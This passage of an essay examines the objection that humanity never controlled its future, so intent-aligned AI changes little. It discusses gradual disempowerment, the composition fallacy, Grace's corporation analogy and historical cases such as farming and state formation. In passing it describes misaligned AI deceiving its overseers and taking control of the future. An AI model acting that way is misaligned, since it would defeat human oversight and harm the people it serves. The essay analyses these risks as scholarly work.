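# Has humanity ever been in control? The objection that aligned AI changes little

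## What is the objection, and what does it answer?

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems behave as people want. Most arguments about AI risk concern failures of alignment, where a system pursues a goal nobody gave it, deceives its overseers and perhaps takes power. Less has been written about what happens if alignment succeeds. Some writers think humanity could lose its say over the future even if every AI system served its owner faithfully. Others reply that humanity never had such a say. Nobody decided on the spread of farming or the transition to the modern world, so on this view there is no control for faithful AI to take away.

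*Intent alignment* means that an AI system tries to do what its *principal* wants it to do. The principal is the person or body the system works for, such as an individual, a firm or a government. The definition deliberately doesn't require the principal to want anything good, and a system can make honest mistakes and still meet it.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) offers an example that gives a reason to keep the definition of alignment thin. Suppose an AI system in 2000 had invented the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. That system might well have counted as aligned by the standards of 2000. If transformers later do great harm, anyone who defines alignment by its consequences must retroactively call the system misaligned, and the word then means little more than "it ended badly". This definition would also settle the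 present dispute in advance, because a world that went wrong could never have contained only aligned AI.

"Loss of control" is also ambiguous. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) observes that most of the literature uses the phrase for people losing control *of an AI system*, and distinguishes this from people losing the ability to influence the world in the ways they want. Intent alignment removes most of the first worry, so the dispute is about the second.

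The main scenario is *gradual disempowerment*, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in them, without any AI seizing power. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), whose six-claim argument depends on how far institutions have relied on human participation. A problem profile from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also called *Gradual disempowerment*, sketches how it might go. A financial firm's AI trading systems beat human traders, and its competitors copy it. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI's strategy, and the share price collapses because the AI's strategy was better. Officials find that they no longer understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them. Signs appear only then that the systems have been pursuing measures of success that fit human interests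 badly. The AIs follow directions throughout. The handover comes from *competitive pressure*, the tendency of actors who decline an advantageous practice to lose out to those who adopt it.

The scenario rests on a point of logic called the *composition charge*, which is that "each principal controls its AI" does not entail "humanity controls the outcome". In a traffic jam, for example, each driver controls a car but nobody controls the jam. The charge targets the idea that alignment is a problem to solve once, after which AI development can safely go ahead. Großmann finds that idea in a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. Großmann replies that alignment "does not compose". Aligned models can form a group that behaves badly, and a well-behaved group can still do damage once it interacts with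 firms, laws and shifting incentives, so people have to establish alignment again at each level.

Großmann cites experiments for this. In one, researchers built multi-agent organisations out of models trained to follow the constitution of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The organisations met business goals better than single models did but scored worse on ethics. Großmann concedes that none of the cited studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so the groups may have inherited their members' flaws. The experiments are therefore fairly weak evidence for the charge as stated, but the charge does not depend on them. To show that one claim does not entail another, it is enough to find one consistent case where the first is true and the second is false, and a very small game provides such a case.

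### Two firms and their obedient AIs

Firms A and B compete in the same market. Each owns a perfectly obedient AI that runs the business, and each must choose whether to automate the jobs of its remaining staff or hold back. A firm that automates alone undercuts its rival and takes its customers. If both automate, neither gains customers and both have paid for the change. Let the payoffs be yearly profits in millions, A's first:

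| | B holds back | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by automating and 3 by holding back. If B automates, A gets 2 by automating and 1 by holding back. A therefore gains 1 by automating whatever B does, and because the table is symmetric, so does B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both automate and get 2 each when they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

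Each principal controls its AI, but the principals together do not control the outcome. Neither AI has malfunctioned. A's owner asked which option paid more, got a correct answer and gave an order, and the AI carried it out. More obedience would not have helped. If both AIs had refused their orders for the sake of the firms' joint interest, the firms would have reached (3, 3), but the AIs would have been defying their principals.

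That is enough to show the logic, but it involves only two firms, not humanity as a whole. Their customers may even be happy with (2, 2) if some of the lost profit reaches them as lower prices. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi sets a stricter test. A future counts as an *evolutionary future* only if competition between actors pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Competition that someone set up for a purpose does not qualify.

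Suppose each firm replaces its AI with a loyal human manager who does whatever the owner wants. The table stays the same, because A's profit $u_A(a, b)$ depends only on what the two firms do, not on who manages them. Since 4 is still more than 3 and 2 is still more than 1, both managers automate and both firms earn 2.

This substitution is the objection in miniature. If loyal people produce the same bad result as loyal machines, the machines did not cause it.

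The same remedy works in both versions. Suppose a government fines any firm 1.5 million a year for automating. Automating alone now yields 2.5, less than 3, and automating alongside the rival yields 0.5, less than 1, so both firms hold back, whoever manages them. But somebody outside the game has to be able to impose that fine, and the table doesn't show who that is or what their power rests on. It also leaves out things that human managers and staff can do and an obedient AI will not, such as walking out or leaking the plan. Replacing people with AI changes nothing in this game because the payoffs and the available moves are held fixed. Anyone who thinks that AI makes a difference has to show that the replacement alters one or the other.

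### The objection, step by step

Written out for humanity as a whole, the objection runs like this:

1. Humanity controls its future only if people can, between them, choose which large outcomes come about. It is not enough that each person controls his or her own actions.
2. Where competitive pressure or random drift is strong, large outcomes arise from many separate actions and nobody chooses them.
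3. Competition and drift have been strong throughout history.
4. So humanity has never controlled its future, and it cannot lose what it never had.
5. Intent-aligned AIs serve their principals as loyal staff did before them, and they leave the competition between principals as it was.
6. Therefore the composition charge names nothing new, and aligned AI changes little.

The objection rests on the same logic as the composition charge, which step 2 applies to people and to the past. The disagreement is over whether AI adds anything to that charge.

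Steps 1 to 4 show at most that "loss of control" is the wrong phrase. The conclusion that aligned AI "changes little" also needs step 5, which applies the two-firm substitution on a larger scale and likewise assumes that replacing the staff changes nothing else. Step 1 can also be challenged because it sets a high bar for control. By a lower standard, such as being able to undo a result that people dislike, humanity might have had some control and could therefore lose it.

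The engineer Edward A. Lee (2021) reached the same position by a different route in *Are We Losing Control?* He writes, "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He first asks who "we" are, and finds it absurd that 7.8 billion people could collectively control anything. He then argues that technology develops by a kind of natural selection in which engineers supply the mutations and use determines what survives. He illustrates this with the French philosopher Alain's account of fishing boats in Brittany. Builders copy existing boats, but a badly made boat sinks before anyone can copy it, so the sea determines which designs survive. Lee also thinks it naïve to expect that bad outcomes would stop if all technologists behaved ethically, which is the composition charge applied to engineers instead of AIs.

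But he also writes that people can still nudge the process, as gentle nudging can turn a supertanker. This is hard to reconcile with step 4, because a nudge is a form of influence, and people can have more or less influence.

### Garfinkel's version

Ben Garfinkel, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, addressed the objection to people who worry about AI. He had noticed that people were describing the danger from misaligned AI less as a quick extinction and more as "humanity losing control of its future". He replied that, in one fairly strong sense, humanity has never controlled its future, and he pointed to ten thousand years of changes, from settled farming onwards, that no one decided on. His short note probably dates from about 2022, since another of his notes in the same thread compares the image generators DALL-E and Imagen. David Manheim has also made a version of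 the objection.

Garfinkel's general claim is that as long as competitive pressures stay strong, or random drift stays substantial, "no generation ever really gets to choose the future". Under competition, a group that chooses a way of life that makes it less competitive loses ground to other groups. Even without rivals, customs and values drift over the generations, and what one generation settled on wears away. Assadi, whose research Garfinkel supervised, develops the argument about competition at length. Garfinkel grants in a footnote that some individuals and groups, such as the early Christians, have had a fairly lasting influence.

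In the discussion below the note, Garfinkel says he is "somewhat pedantically" disputing the phrase "loss of control over the future", not dismissing AI risk. He thinks AI could lead to an alienating and bad future, and that its results could be much worse by present values than the results of the shift to farming were by the values of hunter-gatherers. He separates the question "Will the outcome be worse?" from "Will we have less freedom to choose the outcome?", and the objection concerns only the second.

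Garfinkel illustrates the gap with *The Matrix*, the film in which machines keep people in a simulated world. These people may have hardly less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had twenty thousand years ago, but they have far less control over their own lives. Showing that humanity has lost no control over the long-run future therefore doesn't show that such a world is fine. He then restates the danger as three narrower worries, and notes that each could come true even if AI systems behaved roughly as their users intended.

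### Two readings of "changes little"

The conclusion that aligned AI changes little is open to two readings, and they give opposite advice.

On the reassuring reading, AI brings no new problem. People have always lived with outcomes that nobody chose, and they would continue to do so in a world of obedient AI. Firms have always ended up at (2, 2) in the table, and society has kept functioning.

On the deflating reading, alignment leaves the old problem unsolved. Even perfectly aligned AIs would not put humanity in charge of its future, because the firms using them still end up at (2, 2). Garfinkel concludes that, if the objection is right, people who assumed that solving alignment would nearly secure humanity's control should expect less from technical alignment research, and that research on coordination may become relatively more valuable. He draws a comparison with the Baruch Plan, a proposal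 for international control of nuclear weapons that he says failed for reasons that had much more to do with politics than with the bomb's design.

The deflating reading follows fairly directly from the six steps. The reassuring reading also requires that the old lack of control was bearable and will remain so once AIs do most of the work. History provides some support for this, since 80,000 Hours grants that societal systems have on balance served human interests well enough for people to become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. But Kulveit and colleagues attribute that record to the fact that economies and states could not run without people. If they are right, we can learn little from the record about economies and states that can run without them. This is the *participation reply*, which disputes step 5 on the grounds that replacing the staff also changes the payoffs.

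In *The Coevolution* (Rorotoko, 2020), a piece about his book of the same name, Lee wrote that people who fear losing control of AI will not be reassured to hear that they may never have had it. Neither he nor Garfinkel supports the reassuring reading, so anyone who uses the objection to set aside gradual disempowerment must argue for the missing premise separately.

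## Does the composition charge prove too much?

Anyone who makes the composition charge is accusing someone of the *fallacy of composition*, a mistake logicians have catalogued since Aristotle. The *Fallacies* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it as the error of assuming that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole. For example, every member of an investigative team can be an excellent researcher while the team is a poor one, because the members can't work together.

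Some properties do pass from parts to whole. The website Fallacy Files calls them "expansive," a word it borrows from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Visibility is expansive, because anyone who can see every part of an object can see the object. Invisibility is not, because every visible thing consists of atoms too small to see. Like invisibility, control was not expansive in the example of the two firms, where each owner controlled an AI but the owners together did not control the result.

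Finocchiaro (2013), in *The fallacy of composition and meta-argumentation*, distinguishes three errors that are all called the fallacy of composition. The first confuses "each" with "all", as when someone argues that because a bus burns more petrol than a car, all buses together must burn more than all cars together. The second reasons from the parts of a thing to the whole, as when someone infers that a machine is light because every component is. The third reasons from the members of a group to the group, as when someone concludes that because one farmer gains by grazing cattle on the commons, all the farmers would gain if they all did it.

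The composition charge is closest to the commons case, but here the thing being controlled changes as well as the controller. Each principal controls an AI, whereas humanity is supposed to control an outcome. Even with a single principal, it would be shaky to infer control of the outcome from control of the AI, because a general whose troops obey every order can still lose the battle.

A whole can also be better than its parts. The sociologist Robert Michels argued in 1911 that even parties campaigning for democracy come to be ruled by a few leaders, and concluded that society at large must be too. Finocchiaro recounts the political scientist Robert Dahl's answer that even if every party is an oligarchy, parties competing for votes need not produce an oligarchic state, just as despotic firms competing with each other need not produce a monopoly. Competition left the two firm owners worse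 off, but in Dahl's example it stops any one set of leaders from dominating.

The objector can make the same mistake as Michels by inferring that humanity did not control the spread of farming from the claim that nobody chose it. If "nobody" means no single person or group, this inference commits the fallacy of composition. An electorate decides an election even though no single voter does. The objector has to show that people together could not have chosen differently, and that requires historical evidence rather than logic.

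### What it means to prove too much

An argument *proves too much* when the same reasoning would also prove something plainly false. The LessWrong post *Proving too much* gives the example of someone who says you can't be an atheist because it is impossible to disprove the existence of God. By that reasoning, you couldn't disbelieve in Bigfoot either, so the argument is bad whether or not God exists.

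Accusing an argument of proving too much doesn't show where its fault lies. Mizrahi, in *On Proving Too Much*, illustrates this with Anselm's proof that God, as the greatest conceivable being, must exist. Gaunilo replied that the same steps would prove the existence of a perfect island. If so, either one of the premises is false or the steps are invalid. A more modest critic might say only that Anselm's reasons are inconclusive, since equally good reasons support something implausible. Mizrahi urges anyone who makes the accusation to decide which of these they mean.

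On all three readings, an argument proves too much only if the parallel conclusion is false or at least implausible. Showing that the same reasoning would also prove something true does not weaken the argument.

If we replace the AIs with human staff, the composition charge becomes the claim that "each employer controls its staff" does not entail "humanity controls the outcome". This claim is also true, and hardly anyone would deny it, so the substitution fails as an objection to the charge.

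### Was humanity in control or not?

People can still use history to object to the charge, in two incompatible ways. Applied to the past, the charge implies that humanity was not in control, because nobody chose the sum of everyone's actions. Some people say this is obviously false, so something must be wrong with the charge. Others say it is true, so humanity has no control to lose.

Chin and colleagues come nearest to asserting the first premise. They write that humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" in setting and achieving its goals. They also describe humanity as having no defined seat of authority and no explicit objectives, with goals that emerge from billions of people interacting through markets and culture. Yet they expect that humanity could lose control as local and often rational decisions to delegate accumulate. This is the composition charge, so a person can accept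 the charge and still believe that humanity was in control.

Lee takes the opposite view of the past, but he doesn't refute the charge either. His point about ethical engineers, which he repeats in *Are We In Control?* (Lee, 2024), is the same charge applied to people.

A careful objector might avoid the contradiction by arguing instead that if humanity was in control, the charge is wrong, and if it wasn't, there is nothing to lose. This dilemma is consistent, since the objector no longer has to assert both halves, but the first half fails. If humanity was in control, it has something to lose. Something besides the obedience of everyone's staff must also have given it that control, because obedience alone does not entail control. The objector must then argue that this other factor survives the arrival of AI.

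The objector could also say that humanity had control in a weak sense but lacked it in a strong one, and that may well be right. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an essay discussed below, calls "control" vague and hard to pin down. But an argument has to use the word in one sense throughout. "Humanity never fully chose its future, so it has no influence to lose" equivocates by moving from the strong sense to the weak one. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example of the same fallacy, an argument that death must be happiness because each is the "end" of life. Death is life's end in the sense of its finish, but happiness is its end only in the sense of its goal.

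### From "no control" to "catastrophe"

The composition charge claims only that an inference is invalid. The two-firm game is enough to prove this, and more cases would add nothing to the proof. If clerks, soldiers and factory managers served their employers faithfully while the world drifted somewhere nobody wanted, that is another counterexample to the inference, so it confirms the charge.

Cases where the parts and the whole are both controlled don't refute the charge either. Suppose that in some decade every employer controlled its staff and humanity also controlled the outcome. Inferring the second from the first would still be invalid, just as one excellent team of excellent researchers doesn't show that excellent researchers always make excellent teams.

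But showing that an inference is invalid doesn't show that its conclusion is false. Each principal might control its AI, and humanity might also control the outcome for some other reason. The charge removes one reason to be confident that alignment will be enough, but it doesn't establish how likely things are to go badly.

To get from the charge to a warning, somebody has to add a further argument. A crude version would go like this:

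1. If humanity does not collectively control large outcomes, an existential catastrophe follows.
2. In a world of intent-aligned AI, humanity would not collectively control large outcomes.
3. So in a world of intent-aligned AI, an existential catastrophe follows.

The historical objection seriously weakens this argument. If the objector is right about the past, the second premise is still true when "in a world of intent-aligned AI" is replaced with "in 1950", and the argument then implies a catastrophe that has not happened. The steps are valid, so the first premise must be false (Mizrahi's false-premise reading), and lack of collective control does not bring catastrophe by itself.

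The more careful writers don't rely on that premise. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how well a system, whether a society or an AI, satisfies what humans want, and they call today's societal systems "fairly aligned". An economy could satisfy people fairly well without anybody controlling it, which would explain why the lack of control has been bearable. They claim that certain mechanisms maintain this alignment and that the spread of AI threatens to undermine those mechanisms. Pointing out that nobody was in control before AI does not answer this claim, because the claim is about what AI would change.

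If a house has stood for fifty years without a smoke alarm, that is good evidence that a house can do without one. That evidence becomes much weaker once the owner starts storing petrol in the cellar, even though the house never had an alarm.

### The sameness premise

The objector can reply that obedient AIs add no new danger, because they only do what loyal staff did. This reply works only if replacing human agents with obedient AIs leaves everything else that shaped outcomes as it was. We can call this assumption the *sameness premise*.

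A little notation shows how much this covers. Suppose that a large outcome $y$ depends on what principals want ($w$), how faithfully their agents carry it out ($f$), and everything else ($r$):

$$y = F(w, f, r)$$

"Everything else" includes the payoffs, the moves open to each party, how much work agents can do, and outsiders' power to intervene. Intent alignment affects $f$. If AIs are exactly as faithful as the staff they replace, $f$ doesn't change, but $y$ stays the same only if $w$ and $r$ also do or their changes cancel out. In the two-firm example, $w$ and $r$ stayed the same only by stipulation. Even the assumption that $f$ doesn't change is generous to the objector, since few real workforces have been perfectly obedient.

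Grace points out that the usual arguments for AI risk leave open an empirical question, which is how much new cognitive labour there will be in total. If all the AI systems together are slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann, they probably can't take over the world, but if they match a million present-day civilisations, they probably can. She is discussing AIs that want power for themselves, but quantity alone matters for obedient AIs too. A principal with a million loyal assistants is more powerful than a principal with one, even if both are equally well served. Kulveit and colleagues add that where societal systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those rewards more effectively than people did. The outcome would then be worse even though the incentives hadn't changed and no AI had disobeyed.

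Without the sameness premise, the objection is an argument from analogy. The argument is that past changes happened without anyone choosing them, people came through, and AI is another such change. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls an analogy faulty when the similarities are too remote to support the conclusion. Its example is the inference from "a child who gets a new toy will want to play with it" to "a nation that gets new weapons will want to use them". Whether the spread of farming resembles the spread of AI closely enough is a factual question. Replacing people with AI might weaken what kept institutions responsive to them, which is the participation reply's reason for denying the sameness premise. It might also matter little.

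Rejecting the premise doesn't establish a catastrophe, though, because $r$ could change for the better. The logic of composition doesn't show whether or how $r$ will change, so someone who predicts disaster has to say what changes and in which direction, and someone who predicts that little will change has to defend the claim that $r$ stays roughly the same.

### Grace's corporations

Katja Grace's 2022 essay contains the best-known attempt to answer an AI risk argument by applying it to human organisations instead of AI. She responds to what she calls the basic case for existential risk, which concerns *misaligned* AI and has three stages. First, AI systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human will probably be goal-directed. Second, the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad as an empty universe, because good goals are hard to find and instil. Third, a set of such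 systems would be able to take control of the future from humans, either quickly or by slowly gathering power and resources.

Grace rewrites the case with "corporation" in place of "AI system", and most of it still reads well. Corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. No known procedure gives a corporation exactly the goals people would want it to have, and a corporation that maximises revenue might profit for a time before it gained enough influence to harm society. A corporation can also draw on far more intelligence than a single person has. The argument therefore implies that corporations are on course to take the future from humans. Grace accepts that it identifies real problems with corporations, but notes that people do not generally consider those problems "existentially deadly".

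Grace anticipates the replies that corporations consist of humans, who can restrain them somewhat, and that corporations may not be smart or coherent enough to be so dangerous. She answers that the original argument should then mention these things, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. This is the mildest of Mizrahi's three readings, that the argument is inconclusive as it stands. Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

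Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that existing work already addresses her points or that the points don't apply to a slightly different version of the argument. Giving the second answer to her point about corporations largely concedes her request that people state the missing premise.

Other readers doubted that the parallel conclusion is so absurd. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's version, *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, suggested that people who are especially afraid of AI might find Grace's description of corporations almost as frightening. Another reply on the forum, *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, objects to the choice of example, because the greatest risks should come from the most powerful organisations, and the governments of the United States and China are much larger and more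 powerful than any corporation. This objection is fair, since it is harder to say of governments with nuclear weapons than of companies that none has come close to ending civilisation.

Grace's method also applies to the composition charge. Replacing the AIs in an argument with people is a good way to find the premise the argument depends on, and in both disputes it reveals an unstated claim about how AI differs from what came before. The basic case ends in a prediction of disaster, which looks false when applied to corporations, but the composition charge is that control of the parts doesn't entail control of the whole, which remains true of corporations. For example, a shareholder's control of one firm is no evidence that shareholders, let alone humanity, control the economy.

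Corporations also play different roles in the two arguments. Grace uses the corporation as an analogue for a misaligned AI, since it is powerful and its goals only partly overlap with human goals. In the present dispute, the corporation is often the AI's principal. An intent-aligned AI will faithfully pursue the firm's goals, so its obedience does not narrow the gap between those goals and everyone else's.

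This makes it hard to project the good record of corporations into the future. Each reply Grace anticipates relies on a feature of firms that could change if a firm replaced its staff with obedient AIs. The firm would no longer consist of humans who could rein it in, and it would have more intelligence to draw on. It might also become more coherent, since its workers would have no careers or consciences of their own to pull them away from the owner's plan. Grace also remarks that society keeps even particularly evil people mostly in line by making bad behaviour unprofitable, and that this probably works over a narrower range for more capable creatures. A firm with a vast AI workforce would be more capable in that sense, even with the same owner and goals.

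She also observes that corporate goals overlap with human ones enough that many people broadly favour corporations. That overlap might survive AI replacing human staff if firms still had to sell things to people. So corporations' record is some evidence about firms run by AI, but how strong it is depends on which of these features kept corporations tolerable.

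## Which large changes did nobody choose?

The objection depends on historical cases where people could not collectively have chosen otherwise, or where their preferences made little difference to what happened. Assadi's idea of an evolutionary future offers a test, which compares the world that competition produces with the one the dominant actors would have brought about if they could have chosen beforehand. If the two differ greatly and the difference lasts, competition decided the outcome. The world that competition produces need not be worse. Assadi excludes compromises, where nobody gets exactly what they wanted, because the parties could have agreed to them.

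### Farming

Assadi's main example is the shift from hunting and gathering to farming. Farming can feed more people than foraging on the same amount of land. As farming populations grew, they came into conflict with foragers over land, and the larger side tended to win. The foragers moved away, died or took up farming. After thousands of years of this, nearly everybody lived by farming.

A band could choose to keep foraging, but it couldn't stop its neighbours from planting. To prevent the spread of farming, bands across whole continents would have had to agree not to farm and then enforce the agreement, which Assadi argues was impossible with Stone Age technology.

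Even a small advantage is enough if it lasts. Suppose farmers start as 1 per cent of a region's people, and their growth rate is 0.1 percentage points a year higher than the foragers'. After $t$ years the ratio of farmers to foragers is

$$\frac{N_{\text{farm}}(t)}{N_{\text{forage}}(t)} = \frac{1}{99}\,e^{0.001t}$$

After 5,000 years the ratio of farmers to foragers is about 1.5, so farmers make up 60 per cent of the population. After 10,000 years they make up more than 99 per cent. The numbers are illustrative, but the formula has no term for anyone's preferences. Even if every forager were devoted to foraging, the result would be the same unless that devotion changed the growth rates.

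The formula contains no battles either, which matters because ancient DNA can show that one population replaced another without showing how. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers* (Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues, 2025) modelled the spread of farming into central Europe using genomes from 67 prehistoric individuals. Migrants from Anatolia and the Aegean began the transition, and mixing with local foragers increased afterwards. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) found that incoming farmers replaced Denmark's foragers with little mixing, and that other migrants replaced the farmers about a thousand years later.

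The pattern has exceptions. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow* (2023) reports that the same population remained in Ukraine's lower Dnipro valley for 4,000 years, until the end of the Neolithic, while newcomers brought the change to almost all other parts of Europe. *Let's go fishing* (2021) treats displacement by growing farming populations as part of one of several rival explanations for the rise of agriculture. Proponents of that explanation have tended to treat foraging and farming as incompatible ways of life with nothing lasting in between. Groups that combined fishing, gathering and a few crops may have had more options than Assadi's summary allows.

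Assadi also claims that most people would probably have rejected farming if they had been able to choose. He cites reviews by Clark Larsen (1995) and Patricia Lambert (2009) as evidence that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. The signs include diseased bones and teeth and disturbed growth. A well-known 1984 volume reported declining health in 19 of 21 societies that took up farming. Discover's *Grain, disease, and innovation* quotes the abstract of a later review, which found that most studies since 1984 still reported shorter adults as reliance on farming grew. Discover's writer thought the abstract made the result look tidier than it was.

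Newer work supports the general pattern, but farming can't have caused all of the decline in height, because some of it came first. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (Wells and Stock, 2020) cites 14 analyses from around the world that found declining stature. It also describes places where people first grew slightly taller, or where height held steady or rose, some of them in regions that took up wet rice. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues, 2023) plots the estimated height of 361 people from the central Mediterranean over 30,000 years. Average height was already falling long before farming arrived there about 8,100 years ago. The decline sped up about 9,000 years ago, and height reached its lowest point about 6,500 years ago, then slowly recovered. A 2023 review, *Dairying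 and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*, likewise reports that in many regions bodies shrank before people adopted farming.

The evidence on disease is also mixed. *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia* (2025) notes that researchers still debate whether larger settlements and closer contact with animals helped infections to spread, and that direct evidence is scarce. In the ancient DNA summarised in *Paleopathology Meets Public Health* (2026), pathogens from animals appear only from about 6,500 years ago and peak about 5,000 years ago. If that dating is right, much of the disease arrived long after farming began, so the first farmers could hardly have taken it into account.

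Yet the population rose sharply when farming arrived, according to Parkinson and colleagues, who used 5,263 radiocarbon dates as a rough guide to how many people lived in the region. One explanation, which Wells and Stock develop, is that farmers' bodies put less energy into growth and more into having children and fighting infection. A way of life can spread this way while leaving the people who live it shorter and sicker. Farming may also leave people with less free time. *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* (2024) reports that among the Agta of the Philippines, who both forage and farm, more time spent farming is associated with less sedentary leisure.

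None of this proves that early farmers acted against their own wishes, since bones show growth and illness but not preferences. A family might sensibly have planted a field to feed another child or get through a bad season. But it was not choosing a world of farmers, and once there were more people than wild food could support, their grandchildren could not all go back to foraging. Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

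### Order without a designer

Stone Age bands had no way to make large-scale decisions together. Later societies had parliaments, courts and newspapers, but the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson doubted that they had chosen more of their institutions. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), he wrote that nations stumble upon establishments that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". People try to remove some inconvenience or gain some nearby advantage, and together they produce results that none of them imagined. Ferguson thought this was as true of supposedly enlightened ages as of any other.

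Friedrich Engels wrote in an 1890 letter to Joseph Bloch that everyone else gets in the way of what each person wants, so what emerges is "something that no one willed". He compared this to physical forces that pull in different directions and combine into a single resultant. The letter supports the objection less than that phrase suggests, because Engels goes on to warn against concluding that individual wills count for nothing, since each contributes to the resultant.

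We can see the difference this makes by taking the simplest case, where an outcome $y$ is the average of what $n$ people push for:

$$y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

If everyone pushes for one unit more, $y$ rises by one unit. People's preferences therefore jointly determine $y$, even if nobody wanted exactly that outcome. In the farming formula, by contrast, a change in the foragers' preferences matters only if it changes how fast the two populations grow.

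Markets are often closer to the average than to the farming formula. Friedrich Hayek used tin as an example in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). If someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of it disappears, the price rises and users all over the world economise on it without needing to know why. Nobody designs the result, and Hayek thought no planner could gather enough knowledge to design a better one. He later borrowed Ferguson's phrase for the title of an essay, *The Results of Human Action but not of Human Design* (1967).

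Hayek regarded this kind of order as an achievement. The price of tin responds to what people want and can afford, so a market that nobody controls can still serve its customers. Such a market is therefore a poor example of an evolutionary future. Markets can also produce outcomes that almost no one would have chosen, but the absence of a designer doesn't show that this has happened.

### War and the state

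Garfinkel's *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI* includes the rise of increasingly complex states among the changes that nobody decided on. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the sociologist and historian Charles Tilly explained how this could have happened in Europe. In his account, rulers who wanted to defeat their rivals or keep them out needed armies, and armies cost money. To raise it, they had to tax their subjects and borrow from people with capital, which took officials, records and courts. Much of this apparatus outlasted each war and helped the ruler fight the next one.

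Tilly had summed up the process ten years earlier by saying that war made the state, and the state made war. By his count, Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. He argued that rulers fought and taxed without intending to create national states, and usually without foreseeing that national states would result.

This resembles farming more than the market for tin. A prince who preferred light taxes and a small army risked losing his land to a neighbour who preferred the opposite. But Europe's rulers were few, and they could write to each other, form alliances and sign treaties. So while Tilly's account is good evidence that they did not choose the national state, it is weaker evidence that they could not have chosen something else.

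### Inventions and their spread

Different people have often invented the same thing independently at about the same time, which suggests that inventors can't take technology in any direction they like. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, including calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each developed. Ogburn and Thomas argued that once a culture has the necessary elements and enough able people, someone will combine those elements.

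*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) uses the same kind of evidence to argue that AI will inevitably replace human workers. In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium. In 1937 Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other. The paper also compares the Aztecs with the Spanish. Their societies had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated fields, cities laid out on grids, tax officials and professional armies. The paper concludes that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses now.

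The authors have a commercial interest in this conclusion. They wrote the essay for their company, Mechanize, which wants to automate the whole economy, and it ends by inviting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable". Recruits may find the work easier to accept if they believe refusing it would make no difference. Investors and companies hoping to save money have welcomed start-ups of this kind, as Dyos reported for Fortune, while policy experts and economists have warned of mass unemployment. The authors' commercial interest is a reason to check how well their examples support the argument, though it does not refute it.

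Simultaneous inventions show that individual inventors are replaceable. If Hall had become a lawyer, we would still have cheap aluminium, because Héroult found the same process. But a list of such cases leaves out the inventions that people could have made and didn't, so we can't tell from it how common those were. Hall and Héroult also worked within the same science, so their success shows that the process was within reach by 1886 but doesn't show that the science had to develop as it did. The comparison with the Aztecs avoids the problem of shared science, though Drago objects in *Technocalvinism* that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys and never on carts.

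Simultaneous invention also leaves open whether people have to *use* what they invent. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a largely fixed path and shapes society more than society shapes it. Its critics point to cases where engineers, users and officials argued over a design and could have settled on another. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Allan Dafoe holds that both sides can be right at different scales. People may have real choices about a particular machine in a particular decade, but military and economic competition narrows the options over longer periods and across many societies. Groups that reject a source of wealth or military power tend to lose out to groups that adopt it, or end up copying them.

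Barnett and colleagues need this mechanism to explain the exceptions to their rule. They argue that the United States could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and oil were adequate substitutes, but that many countries built nuclear weapons because those had no close substitute. They accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but reply that it would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that only about one human generation has passed since it became feasible.

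That answer narrows the thesis considerably. Barnett and colleagues now claim that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. This is close to Dafoe's position and much easier to defend than the claim that the course of civilisation is already fixed. Whether full automation is inevitable then depends on how large and immediate its advantages turn out to be, which we can't determine from a list of past inventions. They also accept that people can delay a technology or regulate its use, and either could matter a great deal to those who live through the change.

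### Would values drift without AI?

In the cases so far, competition overrides what people want, but what people want can also drift. In *Are We Losing Control?*, Lee gives the example of Facebook, which changes its users, who then change Facebook.

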